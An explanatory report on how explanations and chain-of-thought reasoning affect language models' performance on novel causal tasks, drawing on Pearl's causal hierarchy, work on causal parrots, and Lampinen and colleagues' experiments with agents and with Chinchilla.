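# Explanations and chain-of-thought reasoning in language models on novel causal tasks

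## What explanations and reasoning traces are, and what makes a task new

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It often answers a question more reliably if its prompt contains worked solutions or explanations of why earlier answers were right, or if it writes out some steps before answering. Much of the early evidence for this came from school arithmetic. In causal tasks, the model instead has to find out what causes what, sometimes in a system that no text describes, and sometimes by choosing an experiment. This report is about how much written reasoning helps with these tasks, and what it contributes when it does help.

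### How models came to write out their reasoning

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, over a vast amount of text so that the model assigns more probability to the token that actually came next. To generate text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. The steps a model writes can therefore affect its answer only if they come before the answer.

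A few-shot prompt puts a few solved examples before a new case. The model continues this text, and its parameters do not change. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared two kinds of few-shot prompt. In the standard prompt, one example asked how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with five and buys two cans of three, and gave only the answer, 11. The model was then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more, and it answered 27. In the chain-of-thought prompt, the example also gave the steps: two cans of three make six, and five plus six is eleven. The model then wrote out steps for the apples and correctly answered 9. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, chain-of-thought prompting more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models. Models well below 100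 billion parameters wrote fluent steps that made no sense, and scored lower than they did with the standard prompt.

Developers have since trained models to write the steps without examples. According to Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, OpenAI's o1 popularized these reasoning models. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI followed about four months later with a published recipe, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. The first version, R1-Zero, uses a template that puts the reasoning before the answer. The model writes 16 attempts at each question, and a program scores each attempt on whether the final answer is right and whether the reasoning sits between the required tags. The training method then subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes the attempts with above-average scores more likely in future. Accuracy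 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

That reward does not depend on what the steps contain, so a sound derivation and a muddled one receive the same reward if both end in the right number. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the later R1, DeepSeek-AI added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the traces more readable but slightly reduced the model's performance.

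By late 2026 the strongest models normally write a reasoning trace. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists no setting that turns reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, though some cheaper models still have one. The comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* page marks reasoning as "always on" for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Even then, a model may answer a simple factual question without a trace, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*.

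A reasoning trace is ordinary text. The blog post *What is reasoning* shows this with GPT-OSS, OpenAI's openly released model family. A marker opens a separate channel, the model writes its steps there, and software separates them from the answer. Users of OpenAI's closed models see at most a summary of the steps, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide. Outside researchers who want to study the steps themselves need an open model or the developer's cooperation.

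### After the outcome, or before the answer

An explanation, as the word is used here, is text about why an outcome occurred or why an answer is right, and it usually follows the outcome. For example:

> Trial: The kitchen lamp won't light, so Mara moves it to a socket in the hall.
> Outcome: It lights.
> Explanation: The hall socket carries current and the kitchen socket does not.

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, precedes the answer:

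> Problem: A lamp doesn't light in the kitchen but does in the hall. What is broken?
> Reasoning: It lights in the hall, so the bulb and the cord work. Only the socket differs.
> Answer: The kitchen socket is broken.

An explanation and a chain of thought can contain nearly the same sentences, but it matters whether those sentences come before or after the answer. Wei and colleagues chose the name "chain of thought" partly because explanations typically come after the answer. When they tested prompts whose examples put the steps after the answer, scores were about the same as with no steps. Next-token prediction would lead us to expect this, since a model that imitates such examples produces a number before it has generated any steps to base it on.

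An explanation can still help in other ways. In training data, it gives the model more text to predict, and learning to predict that text may change what the model learns about the outcome. In a prompt, the model can use the explanation of one trial when it works on the next. Arithmetic tasks are poorly suited to showing either benefit because their difficulty lies in the calculation. An explanation could help a great deal when the difficulty is seeing which feature of a past trial mattered, because it can name that feature.

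### The barometer and the storm

Which feature mattered is a causal question, and a falling barometer is the standard example of how people answer such questions wrongly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), a drop in air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and, shortly afterwards, causes a storm. The barometer does not affect the weather. A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and no loops. The graph for this example has two arrows, from pressure to barometer and from pressure to storm.

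Suppose that the pressure drops on 20 days out of 100, and that a storm follows on 15 of those days and on 4 of the other 80. A barometer tracks the pressure, so a low reading means a 75% chance of a storm. Now suppose someone sets the needle low on days picked by tossing a coin. This is an intervention, which gives a variable its value from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes this as "breaking the arrows" that point into the variable. The needle's position on those days no longer depends on the pressure, and storms follow at the ordinary rate of 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.05, or 19%. The link between reading and storm has disappeared, which indicates, on the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, that it was never causal.

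A logbook of readings and storms contains the 75% figure but not the 19% figure. Someone with only the logbook could not tell whether the needle causes the storms or something else causes both. The data are confounded, meaning they do not show which of several linked factors produces the effect.

Adding a column for pressure helps, but more than one causal graph still fits the data. Once the pressure is known, the reading makes no further difference to the chance of a storm. That pattern fits the true graph, but it fits two others equally well: a chain in which the needle changes the pressure and the pressure causes the storm, and a chain that runs from the storm to the pressure to the needle. Timing rules out the second chain, since the pressure drops before the storm. To rule out the first, someone has to move the needle and see that the pressure doesn't change. Choosing an experiment is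 a separate skill because the experiment has to address the specific doubt in question.

A counterfactual is a question about what would have happened in a given case had something been different. For example, a barometer's needle fell on Tuesday, and then it stormed. It would still have stormed if somebody had jammed the needle that morning, but probably not if the pressure had held. Nobody can run Tuesday again, so the answer has to come from knowledge of how the parts work.

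In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) sorts these questions into three levels: association (what does seeing a low needle tell me about storms?), intervention (what if I set the needle low?) and counterfactuals (what if the needle had not fallen on Tuesday?). The first two are written P(storm | needle low) and P(storm | do(needle low)), which were 75% and 19% above. Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one, so no amount of passive observation is enough on its own to answer a question about an intervention. The 19% was calculated without an experiment, but the calculation relied on the graph, which was not in the logbook. Pearl concluded that no learning machine then in operation could answer questions about interventions it had not met before. It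 is less clear that this limit applies to language models, because much of what people write reports what somebody did and what happened next.

### What can be new about a task

An out-of-distribution task differs in some stated way from the examples or the training data, and the kind of difference matters a lot. The mildest change is new items of a familiar kind, such as apples instead of tennis balls. Wei and colleagues had models join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn", and a new two-word name is a change of this kind. They also tested names of three and four words when every example had two, which was harder because it required a longer chain of steps. Prompts that didn't show the steps failed on these longer names. With steps, scores rose with the size of the model but stayed below those for two-word names, on which the largest model was nearly perfect.

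A task can also be new because it requires a new combination of familiar steps. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) isolates this case with training data that contain single steps but no complete trace linking them, and a test that requires the linked sequence.

A task with a new causal structure may have only familiar variables, but they affect each other differently, as they would if a barometer's needle drove the weather. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, for example, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) kept one causal link out of all the training data, then tested on systems where that link mattered most.

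Finally, the rule itself can be unfamiliar. For example, a model's examples might all show lamps that light when either or both of two switches are on, while the new lamp lights only when exactly one is on. Both lamps have the same causal graph, with an arrow from each switch to the light, because the graph does not show how the causes combine.

Success with one of these changes is weak evidence about the others. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) reports a failure that shows this. The rule replaces each letter with the one thirteen places further on, so AABD becomes NNOQ, and applying the rule again gives AABD back. A model trained to apply the rule twice was given a problem that required applying it once. It padded its trace to the same length as those in training. The last four letters of the padding were NNOQ, the right answer, but the model then answered AABD. The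 problem was easier than the ones in training and used no unfamiliar step. A test with new letters and the usual two steps would not have exposed the fault.

Models perform just as unevenly on causal questions posed in text. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) reviews tests that Yu and colleagues ran in 2025 on DeepSeek, GPT, Claude and other models. The models accurately picked the likelier cause in passages of a few sentences, but their performance fell sharply when they graded the strength of causes in a more complex case. They also did very well on a set of counterfactual questions, but each of those typically changes a single premise, and Zhao and colleagues infer little from this about situations with many interacting events. A claim that a model generalizes to new causal tasks is therefore informative only if it specifies what was new about them.

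### Whether it helps, and whether it does the inferring

Researchers can test whether explanations and reasoning traces raise performance on new causal tasks by comparing scores with and without them. A difference in scores cannot show whether the model infers its answer through the written reasoning or through separate computation in the network. Wei and colleagues had such scores but still left open whether the network is "reasoning" at all.

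Models can solve some problems without writing a reasoning trace, so the network can carry out whatever inference those problems require internally. In one task from Wei and colleagues, the model must say whether a coin is still heads up after some people flip it and others do not. The largest PaLM model solved this task without writing any steps, as long as the number of people matched the examples in the prompt. On one-step arithmetic problems, writing out steps barely improved performance or made it worse.

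A trace can also be false yet accurately report what led to the answer. In an example from UT Austin slides on prompting with explanations, GPT-3 reads a short passage in which one photographer, Yelena Yemchuk, is Ukrainian and another is Croatian. The model wrote that Yemchuk is Croatian and answered "Croatian". That statement contradicts the passage, but the answer follows from it, so the trace may well be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace accurately reports what led to the answer.

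An invented example shows how an unfaithful trace could improve a model's answer. A model is given the barometer logbook, with a note of the days when somebody set the needle by hand, and is asked whether the needle causes storms. Without a trace, it answers yes, because low readings and storms occur together. With a trace, it lists the hand-set days, states that storms were no more common on them, and correctly answers no. But suppose the answer changed because the model had written "barometer" several times, and that word often appears in its training text near the remark that barometers do not cause storms. The trace would then be unfaithful, because the hand-set days it cites did not affect the answer.

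To find out, one could alter the logbook so that storms do follow the hand-set needle. A model that infers from the record will change its answer, while one that relies on the remembered remark will still answer no, perhaps with an equally tidy trace. Tasks with a new causal structure are similarly useful because a model can't remember a remark about a system invented for the test.

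## Learning about causes from records of experiments and explanations

A language model first learns passively, by predicting recorded text without being able to act and see what happens. In 2018 Pearl placed passive learning at the level of association, alongside ordinary curve-fitting and below questions about interventions. Some researchers objected that deep learning does more than fit curves because its methods guard against overfitting. Pearl replied that a system stays at the level of association whatever property of the observed data it optimizes, if it makes no reference to "the world outside the data".

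Pearl gave up part of this position after ChatGPT appeared. He said in an interview with Mackenzie (2023), *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, that he had overlooked that training text can contain causal information, so the barriers between the levels no longer hold when the data are text. He had asked ChatGPT whether a prisoner shot by two soldiers on a captain's signal would have lived if the first soldier had held his fire. After some prompting, it correctly answered that the second soldier's shot would have killed the prisoner anyway. Pearl still thought that ChatGPT had no causal model, and he expected it to need prompting from scratch on a problem about inoculations with the same causal structure.

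### Reciting causal facts

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) formalized how a system could get correct causal answers from text without being able to derive them. For example, a scientist can learn that altitude affects temperature by measuring both in many cities and inferring the causal direction, or by reading about it in Wikipedia. According to a theorem about Pearl's hierarchy, observations do not settle causal questions without added causal assumptions. Zečević and colleagues pointed out that the text a model observes can contain those assumptions.

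Their formal version uses structural causal models (SCMs). An SCM is a causal graph plus an equation for each variable, which computes its value from its direct causes and chance factors. Their example is the finding that countries that eat a lot of chocolate also win many Nobel prizes, presumably because both go with wealth. Suppose half of all countries are rich. A rich country eats a lot of chocolate if one fair coin lands heads, and has many laureates if a second fair coin does. A poor country neither eats a lot of chocolate nor has many laureates.

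- Over all countries, the chance of many laureates is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
- Every country that eats a lot of chocolate is rich, so among those countries the chance is 1/2.
- Making a country eat more chocolate does not make it rich, so P(many laureates | do(much chocolate)) is still 1/4.

Someone who has only the figures for chocolate and laureates sees the 1/2 but cannot tell whether chocolate is responsible. Suppose a second SCM has a single variable, W, whose value is the causal graph of the first, with one arrow from wealth to chocolate and one from wealth to laureates. Anyone who observes W can see that no arrow runs from chocolate to laureates and conclude that the answer to the question about the intervention is 1/4. Observation of W alone therefore answers an interventional question about the countries. Zečević and colleagues call the second SCM a *meta SCM* with respect to the first.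 In a training corpus, a sentence stating that wealth explains both figures provides the same information as W.

Zečević and colleagues conjectured that a language model answers a causal question correctly only if its training data contained the fact and reciting it minimized the training error. The model would then be a "causal parrot". Proving this would require identifying the meta SCM behind the causal statements in the training data, showing that those statements minimize the training error as answers, and showing that models do give them. They considered the first two steps infeasible, or nearly so, and tested only the third. They asked GPT-3, GPT-4 and two other models for the causal graphs of six small data sets. The models got some links right and others wrong, and GPT-3 could produce a very different graph when the wording of the question changed. These results are consistent with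 the conjecture, but a model that reasoned poorly about causes could also produce them.

Another of their tests does not fit the conjecture well. The prompt described causal chains among invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, and asked whether one caused another. GPT-3 got none of the six questions right, and GPT-4 got all six right without any worked examples. GPT-4 is very unlikely to have recalled facts about invented things, so it must at least have applied a general pattern to new words, although six short questions are a small sample.

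Better evidence for recitation comes from models whose training text is public. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, counted how often causal statements occur in the training corpora of two such models, OLMo and BLOOM. OLMo's corpus contains "smoking causes lung cancer" 13,652 times and "lung cancer causes smoking" 99 times. The models tended to answer more accurately about relations that their corpus stated more often, and they were less confident of a correct relation when the reversed statement was relatively common. Because no search can find every paraphrase of a causal claim, Feng and colleagues also made up 100 relations between nonexistent things such as "blaonge" and "goloneke". They inserted each relation into ordinary documents between 0 and 1,000 times and trained OLMo further on those documents. Accuracy rose with the number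 of insertions, with a correlation of 0.97.

So models do recite. But a model has only its memory to use in answering a question such as "Does blaonge cause goloneke?", so its answer doesn't show what it would do with evidence about a new system.

### Copying a method instead of a fact

Lampinen and colleagues answered both Pearl and the parrots thesis by distinguishing passive learning, in which the learner doesn't act, from observational data, which nobody intervened to produce. A student who reads a report of a drug trial learns passively, but the trial was still an experiment. The internet has many records of experiments, including scientific papers and accounts of how somebody tracked down a bug in a program, often with explanations of the results. A learner might pick up methods of investigation from these records as well as facts. A method of debugging may carry over to other programs,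 where facts about the original program are of little use.

Their formal argument goes as follows. A system has n variables, X1 to Xn, linked by a causal graph. The learner sees their current values and can carry out interventions of the form do(Xi = x). It trains on the records of an expert who deals with many different systems, always in two phases:

1. *Experiment*: do(X1 = x1), do(X2 = x2), and so on up to do(Xn = xn).
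2. *Exploit*: given a goal, such as a high value of X3, take the action that the results show to be best.

The first phase is a fixed list of actions, so a learner that imitates the records well will carry out the same list on a new system. It will then have seen the effect of setting every variable, which is enough to identify the graph. In the second phase, it has to use those results to choose an action. The records contain many examples of the expert doing this, and the learner now has the same information the expert would have. The learner may still choose wrongly, but no theorem about passive data implies that it must.

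The argument's main assumption is that the learner can intervene at test time. It also assumes a finite graph without loops, an expert who runs experiments, and a learner that can set each variable. If causes interact, as when a lamp lights only if two switches are both on, the learner has to set several variables at once. Lampinen and colleagues assumed linear effects with random noise for simplicity, and said many such details are easy to change.

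None of this contradicts Pearl's hierarchy. The model learns the facts about the new system from interventions, as the hierarchy requires, and passive training teaches it only how to get and use those facts.

Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, makes the bolder philosophical claim that training on text itself works somewhat like an experiment. A model is trained on similar word sequences in many different contexts and learns which words make a difference to what follows. Pietsch compares this with varying one circumstance at a time in a laboratory. However, words can make a difference to what follows in a text without describing a cause of it in the world. In a logbook of barometer readings, the words "needle low" make a difference to whether "storm" comes next, even though the needle has no effect on the weather.

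### Five variables and a missing link

Lampinen and colleagues tested the argument on a small network trained from scratch. In each episode, a program generates a new causal graph over five variables, A to E. Some variables have no causes, and the others have one or two, each with a weight between −2 and 2. The value of a variable with causes is their weighted sum plus noise, divided by five if the result is negative. The learner has five steps in which to explore. At each step it sets one variable to 4 or −4 and sees all five values before and after. The program then names a variable, and the learner has to make that variable as large as possible.

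The expert is another program. It sets each variable in turn, starting from a randomly chosen one, then works out the graph and picks the best intervention. During training, the learner only adjusts its parameters to make the expert's recorded actions more probable, and takes no actions itself.

D never affected E in the training records, either directly or through other variables, though the two could be correlated because something else influenced both. In the test graphs, E depended on D more strongly than on anything else, and the program set a high E as the goal. In one version, the best action was to set D itself, and in the other it was to set a variable that affected E through D. The network had a separate input for each variable and a separate output for each action, so its design did not build in the assumption that what holds for A and E could hold for D and E.

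The learner came close to the highest possible reward in both versions. Simple rules of thumb often pick the right action too, so Lampinen and colleagues used a better test than reward and compared the learner's choices with those of four simpler policies. One repeats whichever exploratory action left E highest. Another finds the action that changed E the most, and flips its sign if E went down. The other two use only correlations and ignore which variable was set in each experiment. One of them relates E to each other variable separately, the other relates E to all of them at once, and both then set the variable with the steepest slope. The learner's actions agreed with the expert's significantly more often than with those of any simpler policy.

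The learner had tried each variable at only one of its two settings, so the best action was sometimes one it had not tried. In Mackenzie's interview, Pearl put reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its own actions, at "level one and three-fourths" of the hierarchy, and said that a chess program trained this way can infer nothing about a move it hasn't tried or about two interventions combined. The five-variable learner could, to a modest extent, infer the effects of actions it hadn't tried, though the rule that flips the sign can do this too. Each of the learner's actions set only one variable, so the experiment didn't test inferences about combined interventions.

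The fixed routine of setting every variable would be impractical in a real laboratory, where a scientist has to decide which of many variables are worth testing. In a follow-up with ten variables, only five mattered in any episode, and a cue marked which ones. The expert tested only those five. Lampinen and colleagues left some sets of five out of the training records. When tested on these sets, the learner soon handled them correctly, setting each marked variable once and leaving the others alone.

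Several variations show what the result depends on:

- *No intervention.* When Lampinen and colleagues removed the exploration phase from both training and testing, or let the learner only watch the variables fluctuate, it did much worse, even on the kinds of graph it had trained on. Watching was better than nothing.
- *Fewer graphs.* The main training set allowed 1,277 different graph structures. With 428, the learner still coped with some new graphs, though less well. With 195, it did poorly, and its test performance showed signs of overfitting as training went on.
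- *A different kind of effect.* A learner trained on purely linear graphs still earned over 75% of the best possible reward on nonlinear ones.

The drop at 195 matters most for language models. The network learned something general only when its training records included experiments on many different structures. Nobody knows how many different structures the experiments described on the internet cover.

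### When somebody else has done the experiments

A language model often cannot intervene, but its prompt may contain the results of other people's interventions. *Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) tested this case with small models trained on invented systems. In each of 50 test systems, a hidden common cause makes X and Y move in opposite directions, even though raising X raises Y. Similarly, patients who take more of a drug can be in worse health even though the drug helps, because the sickest patients take the most. The model receives a few records and has to predict Y for various settings of X.

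| Records in the context | Right direction | Reversed | No clear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions on X only | 41 | 4 | 5 |
| Interventions and ordinary observations | 18 | 19 | 13 |
| Ordinary observations only | 7 | 29 | 14 |

A model can therefore use experiments that it did not run, but it often reverts to the misleading correlation when the records also include ordinary observations. When Xun deleted the observations from the context of a model trained on mixed records, the model gave the right direction in seven of the nine systems tested, so it had learned to use interventions and the observations had interfered. Doubling the number of interventions without deleting the observations did not help. Raising the share of interventional examples in training also did not help when the context held only observations. In models of nearly a billion parameters, about 36 times larger,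 mixed records still led to reversals in 14 of 44 systems, compared with 3 of 50 with interventions alone.

The figure of 41 somewhat overstates the models' ability. Raising X raised Y in every training system, so "up" was a good guess whatever the records contained. When Xun tested the models on systems adapted from CLadder, a set of textbook causal problems, they mostly predicted "up" even when the correct answer was "down". After retraining with effects in both directions, the model that saw only interventions learned to read the direction from its records, but only on systems like those in training. It still leaned toward "up" on the textbook systems.

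Text that describes an experiment is usually surrounded by many ordinary observations. Xun's results suggest that a passive learner may need help identifying which part of a record contains the causal information, and an explanation can give that help.

### Learning to predict explanations

Evidence on this comes from a game in which an agent has to find the odd one out. The agent sees an image of a room containing objects that differ in color, shape and texture. In each episode only one of these dimensions counts, and the agent isn't told which. It gets a reward only for picking up an object that is unique along that dimension. In the first three trials no object is unique, but the agent can use a magic wand to change one feature of one object. For example, it might turn a square into the only triangle, pick it up and see whether a reward follows. If so, shape is the dimension that counts.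 In the fourth trial the wand no longer works, and one object is unique in color, another in shape and a third in texture, so the agent can choose reliably only if it has learned something from its experiments.

Experimenting is harder in some rooms. If two objects are red and two are blue, turning a red one blue leaves the other as the only red one, and the agent has to pick up an object it didn't touch.

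Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, trained agents on this game by reinforcement learning. The agents acted for themselves and learned from reward. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues then used it for passive learning in 2023, with a hand-written expert to imitate. Both teams added explanations in the same way. The network has a memory that keeps track of the episode. One output reads the memory and chooses actions. A second output reads the same memory and produces words, and during training the environment supplies the words it should have produced, for instance that the choice was correct because shape is what counts and this object is the only square. In the passive version of the wand game, the quantity that training reduces is

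L = L(action) + 0.1 × L(explanation)

The first term is small when the network gives a high probability to the expert's action. The second is the sum of the negative log probabilities that the network gave to the words of the explanation. The agent never receives the explanation as input and doesn't need one at test time, so any benefit has to come through the shared memory. To predict an explanation which says that shape matters, the network must store what its experiment revealed, and the output that chooses actions can then use that information.

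The benefit in the 2022 experiments was large. The table gives the percentage of correct choices at the end of training. In the first two rows, the agent has no wand and only has to find the odd one out.

| Task | With explanations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, flat room | 91.3 | 61.9 |
| Odd one out, 3D room | 92.7 | 29.5 |
| Experimenting, easier rooms | 96.9 | 24.0 |
| Experimenting, harder rooms | 90.5 | 24.6 |

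Without explanations, the agents in the flat room mastered episodes that depended on position, partly learned those that depended on color, and barely learned those that depended on shape or texture. They favored the features that such networks learn most easily. When Lampinen and colleagues made only position and color relevant, explanations gave no advantage.

The passive learners also did much better with explanations than without. This is more surprising, because they had the expert's correct action to copy at every step. With explanations, they handled new combinations of features as well as familiar ones. They also succeeded when all three dimensions had the difficult paired arrangement, although they had trained only on rooms where at most two did.

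### One set of data and three ways to generalize

In the wand game, reward eventually shows which dimension matters. In a separate experiment, it could not, because the rewarded object in training was the odd one out in color, shape and texture all at once. The rules "pick the odd color", "pick the odd shape" and "pick the odd texture" therefore all fitted the training data perfectly, and more of the same data would not have distinguished them. At test, one object had the odd color, another the odd shape and a third the odd texture.

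In the 2022 study, agents trained without explanations chose the odd color 55% of the time, the odd shape 24% and the odd texture 15%. Other agents got the same kind of training but also learned to predict explanations that mentioned only one dimension. They chose the object that was odd in that dimension 96% of the time for color, 88% for shape and 86% for texture. Lampinen and colleagues repeated this with passive learners that imitated one expert. These learners also generalized by shape or texture, depending on which their explanations had been about.

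This answers Pearl's objection about confounded data in one respect. The explanations added information that the observations and rewards lacked, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that explanations could be the "reference to the world outside the data" that Pearl asked for. But whoever wrote the explanations decided which feature mattered, and the network followed them rather than discovering this itself. It followed them about as readily for texture as for shape, so consistently wrong explanations would presumably influence it just as strongly. Explanations could therefore either help or mislead a language model trained on what people write, because people explain many things incorrectly.

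### Which explanations help

The 2022 study included several checks on whether any extra prediction task would have improved the agents. Agents in the flat room also had to reconstruct the image they saw, which supplies far more information than a sentence does, but this was not enough for them to learn the tasks without explanations. Explanations drawn at random from other situations gave no benefit. With explanations that fitted the room but ignored what the agent had just done, agents learned the basic task more slowly and did not learn the task that required experimenting. Teaching agents the features through separate exercises, such as "find the red object", did not help much either. The explanations that worked tied the agent's own action to the hidden structure of the task.

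*Tell me why!* also compares two kinds of text. A property explanation comes before the choice and describes the object in front of the agent, for instance as a solid green triangle. A reward explanation comes after the choice and explains why it was right or wrong. Property explanations are descriptions, and Lampinen and colleagues admit that the boundary between description and explanation is vague. They count these descriptions as explanations because the text mentions only features that matter for the task.

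In the flat room, agents could learn from either property or reward explanations, and learned faster with both. In the 3D room, where the agent seldom sees all the objects at once, property explanations helped more, probably because the agent learned from them what to remember. In the harder experimenting rooms, agents learned nothing from property explanations alone; they needed reward explanations, and did best with both. A reward explanation such as "incorrect, the dimension is shape" connects a failed experiment with the choice to be made three trials later, which a description of a triangle doesn't do. Reward explanations gave the agent considerable help in these tasks, because they named the hidden dimension even after a failed attempt.

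### From small agents to language models

Small agents are useful as evidence because researchers can know what their training data contains. Lampinen and colleagues wrote the program that produced the data, so they know that D never affected E in it. Nobody can be that sure about a causal link in a trillion words of internet text. The agents' success therefore refutes the claim that a passive learner can only repeat causal structures it has already met. By removing one element at a time, the researchers also found that the agents needed interventions at test, varied training graphs and, in the harder game, explanations.

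The results with these agents leave open whether language models learn in the same way. The agents trained on as many fresh episodes as they needed, with a near-perfect expert and explanations that a program generated from the true answer. They could set every variable that mattered, and no variable affected itself through a feedback loop, as prices and wages do. Internet text includes experiments that people did badly or reported only in part, and much of it describes no experiment at all. Other differences favor language models. The agents started with no knowledge of language and had to see similar explanations many times, while a language model may be able to use a single explanation in its prompt. Many current models also act during training and have tools for running experiments, so the crucial assumption about test time can hold for them. Lampinen and colleagues partly addressed this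 question by giving a text version of the wand game to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters.

Explanations also enter the two kinds of training differently. The agents only had to predict them. When Lampinen and colleagues supplied explanations as input instead in 2022, the agents did no better than with no explanations. Using explanations as both input and target was worse than using them as targets alone, presumably because the network could copy the text without learning the task. Language models fall in between, because they predict each word of an explanation before receiving it as input for what follows. The 2022 study did not test this arrangement.

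## Explanations in the prompt and a causal rule absent from the examples

The agents in the wand game learned by predicting explanations, but a language model that gets explanations in its prompt can only use them as context and generate similar text. In 2023, Lampinen and colleagues tested whether that was enough for Chinchilla to win a version of the game whose hidden rule appeared in none of the examples in its prompt. Chinchilla had learned only to predict the next word, with no later training to follow instructions or act.

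### One game from start to finish

The text version is simpler than the game the agents played. It has three objects, described in words, and no room to walk around in. In each of the three experimental trials, the objects start out identical, so the player can always test a feature by picking up the object it has just changed. Lampinen and colleagues print one such game, in which shape is the dimension that counts:

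| Trial | Objects at the start | Change | Reward | Explanation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three striped white squares | A turns pink | No | Color is not what counts |
| 2 | Three striped black ellipses | B becomes a trapezoid | Yes | A unique shape earns the reward |
| 3 | Three solid red pentagons | C becomes striped | No | Texture is not what counts |

In the fourth trial, the objects are a solid purple ellipse (A), a solid green trapezoid (B) and a striped green ellipse (C), so A has the odd color, B the odd shape and C the odd texture. The reasoning trace before the choice begins with "Let's think step by step", repeats the rule that a unique shape earns the reward, and ends with the choice of B because A and C are ellipses and B is the only trapezoid. If texture had determined the reward, C would have been the right choice.

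Chinchilla's prompt contained four complete games like this one, played by a program that always tried color first, then shape, then texture. The model then had to play a new game. For each move, the researchers calculated the probability the model assigned to each permitted continuation (A, B or C for the object; color, shape or texture for the change) and used the most probable one. The model wrote the explanations and the final trace itself, and these stayed in the prompt for the rest of the game, whether they were right or wrong.

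The objects start out identical, so it does not matter which one the model changes. Each experiment therefore only requires picking one of three words, and a model that copies the order in the examples will collect all the evidence it needs. The last choice is harder because the model has to connect a reward from an earlier trial with three new objects.

### A dimension that never counted

In the example games, only two of the three dimensions ever counted, such as color and shape, but in the test game the third one did. Lampinen and colleagues ran the experiment three ways, leaving out each dimension in turn. The agents had faced nothing like this, since each dimension had counted in some of their training games. Random guessing in the last trial is right a third of the time, but a model that keeps choosing by the two familiar dimensions is always wrong, because each object is odd in exactly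 one way.

The choice of examples can matter a great deal in few-shot prompts, so the researchers tested different sets. For each condition, they drew ten random sets of four games, tried each set on the same 20 new games and kept the best. They did this three times per condition. The 20 games involved only the familiar dimensions, so the selection revealed nothing about the missing one, and the researchers used the same procedure for prompts with and without explanations. The comparison between conditions is therefore fair, but the scores reflect the performance of good prompts rather than typical ones.

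When the examples contained only moves and rewards, Chinchilla had some success in new games about the familiar dimensions but did not generalize to the missing one. When the examples also included explanations and traces, it succeeded at both. Explanations alone raised the average considerably, and so did traces alone, but the results were most reliable with both.

They also tried replacing the explanations and traces with an instruction at the start of each game. The instruction was that the player must choose an object that is unique along the "correct" dimension, and that changing an object can make it unique along some dimension, though perhaps not the correct one. This is a fair summary of the game, and arguably clearer than what a reader could work out from the explanations, but it produced some generalization at best.

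Chinchilla also generalized better when the dimension missing from the examples was texture than when it was color or shape, whereas the agents that learned without explanations had favored color. Lampinen and colleagues suggest a link to biases toward certain features that earlier work had found in similar networks. Another possible explanation is the order of the experiments. The model always tested texture last, so in a texture game the successful experiment came immediately before the final choice, while in a color game two failures separated them. Running the experiments in a different order would show whether the advantage comes from texture or from being tested last.

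Finally, the researchers added a fourth object to the last trial, one that was not unique in any way, although every example game had only three objects. Scores fell somewhat but stayed far above the 25% expected from random guessing.

### When the expert stops experimenting

The program that played the example games went on to test shape and texture even if color had earned a reward in the first trial. A more efficient player would stop testing and collect the reward twice more, as the expert that the agents imitated had done. When Lampinen and colleagues gave Chinchilla examples from this more efficient kind of player, its performance dropped noticeably, and it dropped drastically when texture was the dimension missing from the examples.

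The examples the model had in that case show why. When color matters, the sensible player changes color three times. When shape matters, the player tries color, fails, and then changes shape twice. No example game includes a change of texture or more than one failed experiment. In the test game, the model fails with color and then with shape, and has to change texture without a precedent.

Texture had been the easiest dimension to generalize to, but changing only how the example games were played made it by far the hardest. Success evidently depended a lot on whether the examples contained the sequence of events the test required. The model even did somewhat worse in new games about color and shape, where a second failure could not occur if it followed the usual order.

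This result qualifies the argument that a model can learn how to investigate from records of other people's experiments. An efficient investigator's record leaves out tests that proved unnecessary, so a reader who later needs one of them has no example to follow. Lampinen and colleagues think more examples might solve the problem but did not try this.

### What the added text could be doing

The explanations that Chinchilla writes during a test game can't add facts, because the record already shows which change earned a reward. If they help, it must be because the model can use the same facts more easily when they are stated as an explanation, or because the explanations in the examples had already conveyed what kind of game this is.

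They might do so by naming the hidden property, uniqueness. Without explanations or traces, the example games contain the words "color", "shape" and "texture" but never mention being unique, and a player has to notice that the chosen object is always the odd one out in some respect. The instruction also supplies this idea, so if the idea were all that mattered, the instruction should have worked about as well as the explanations.

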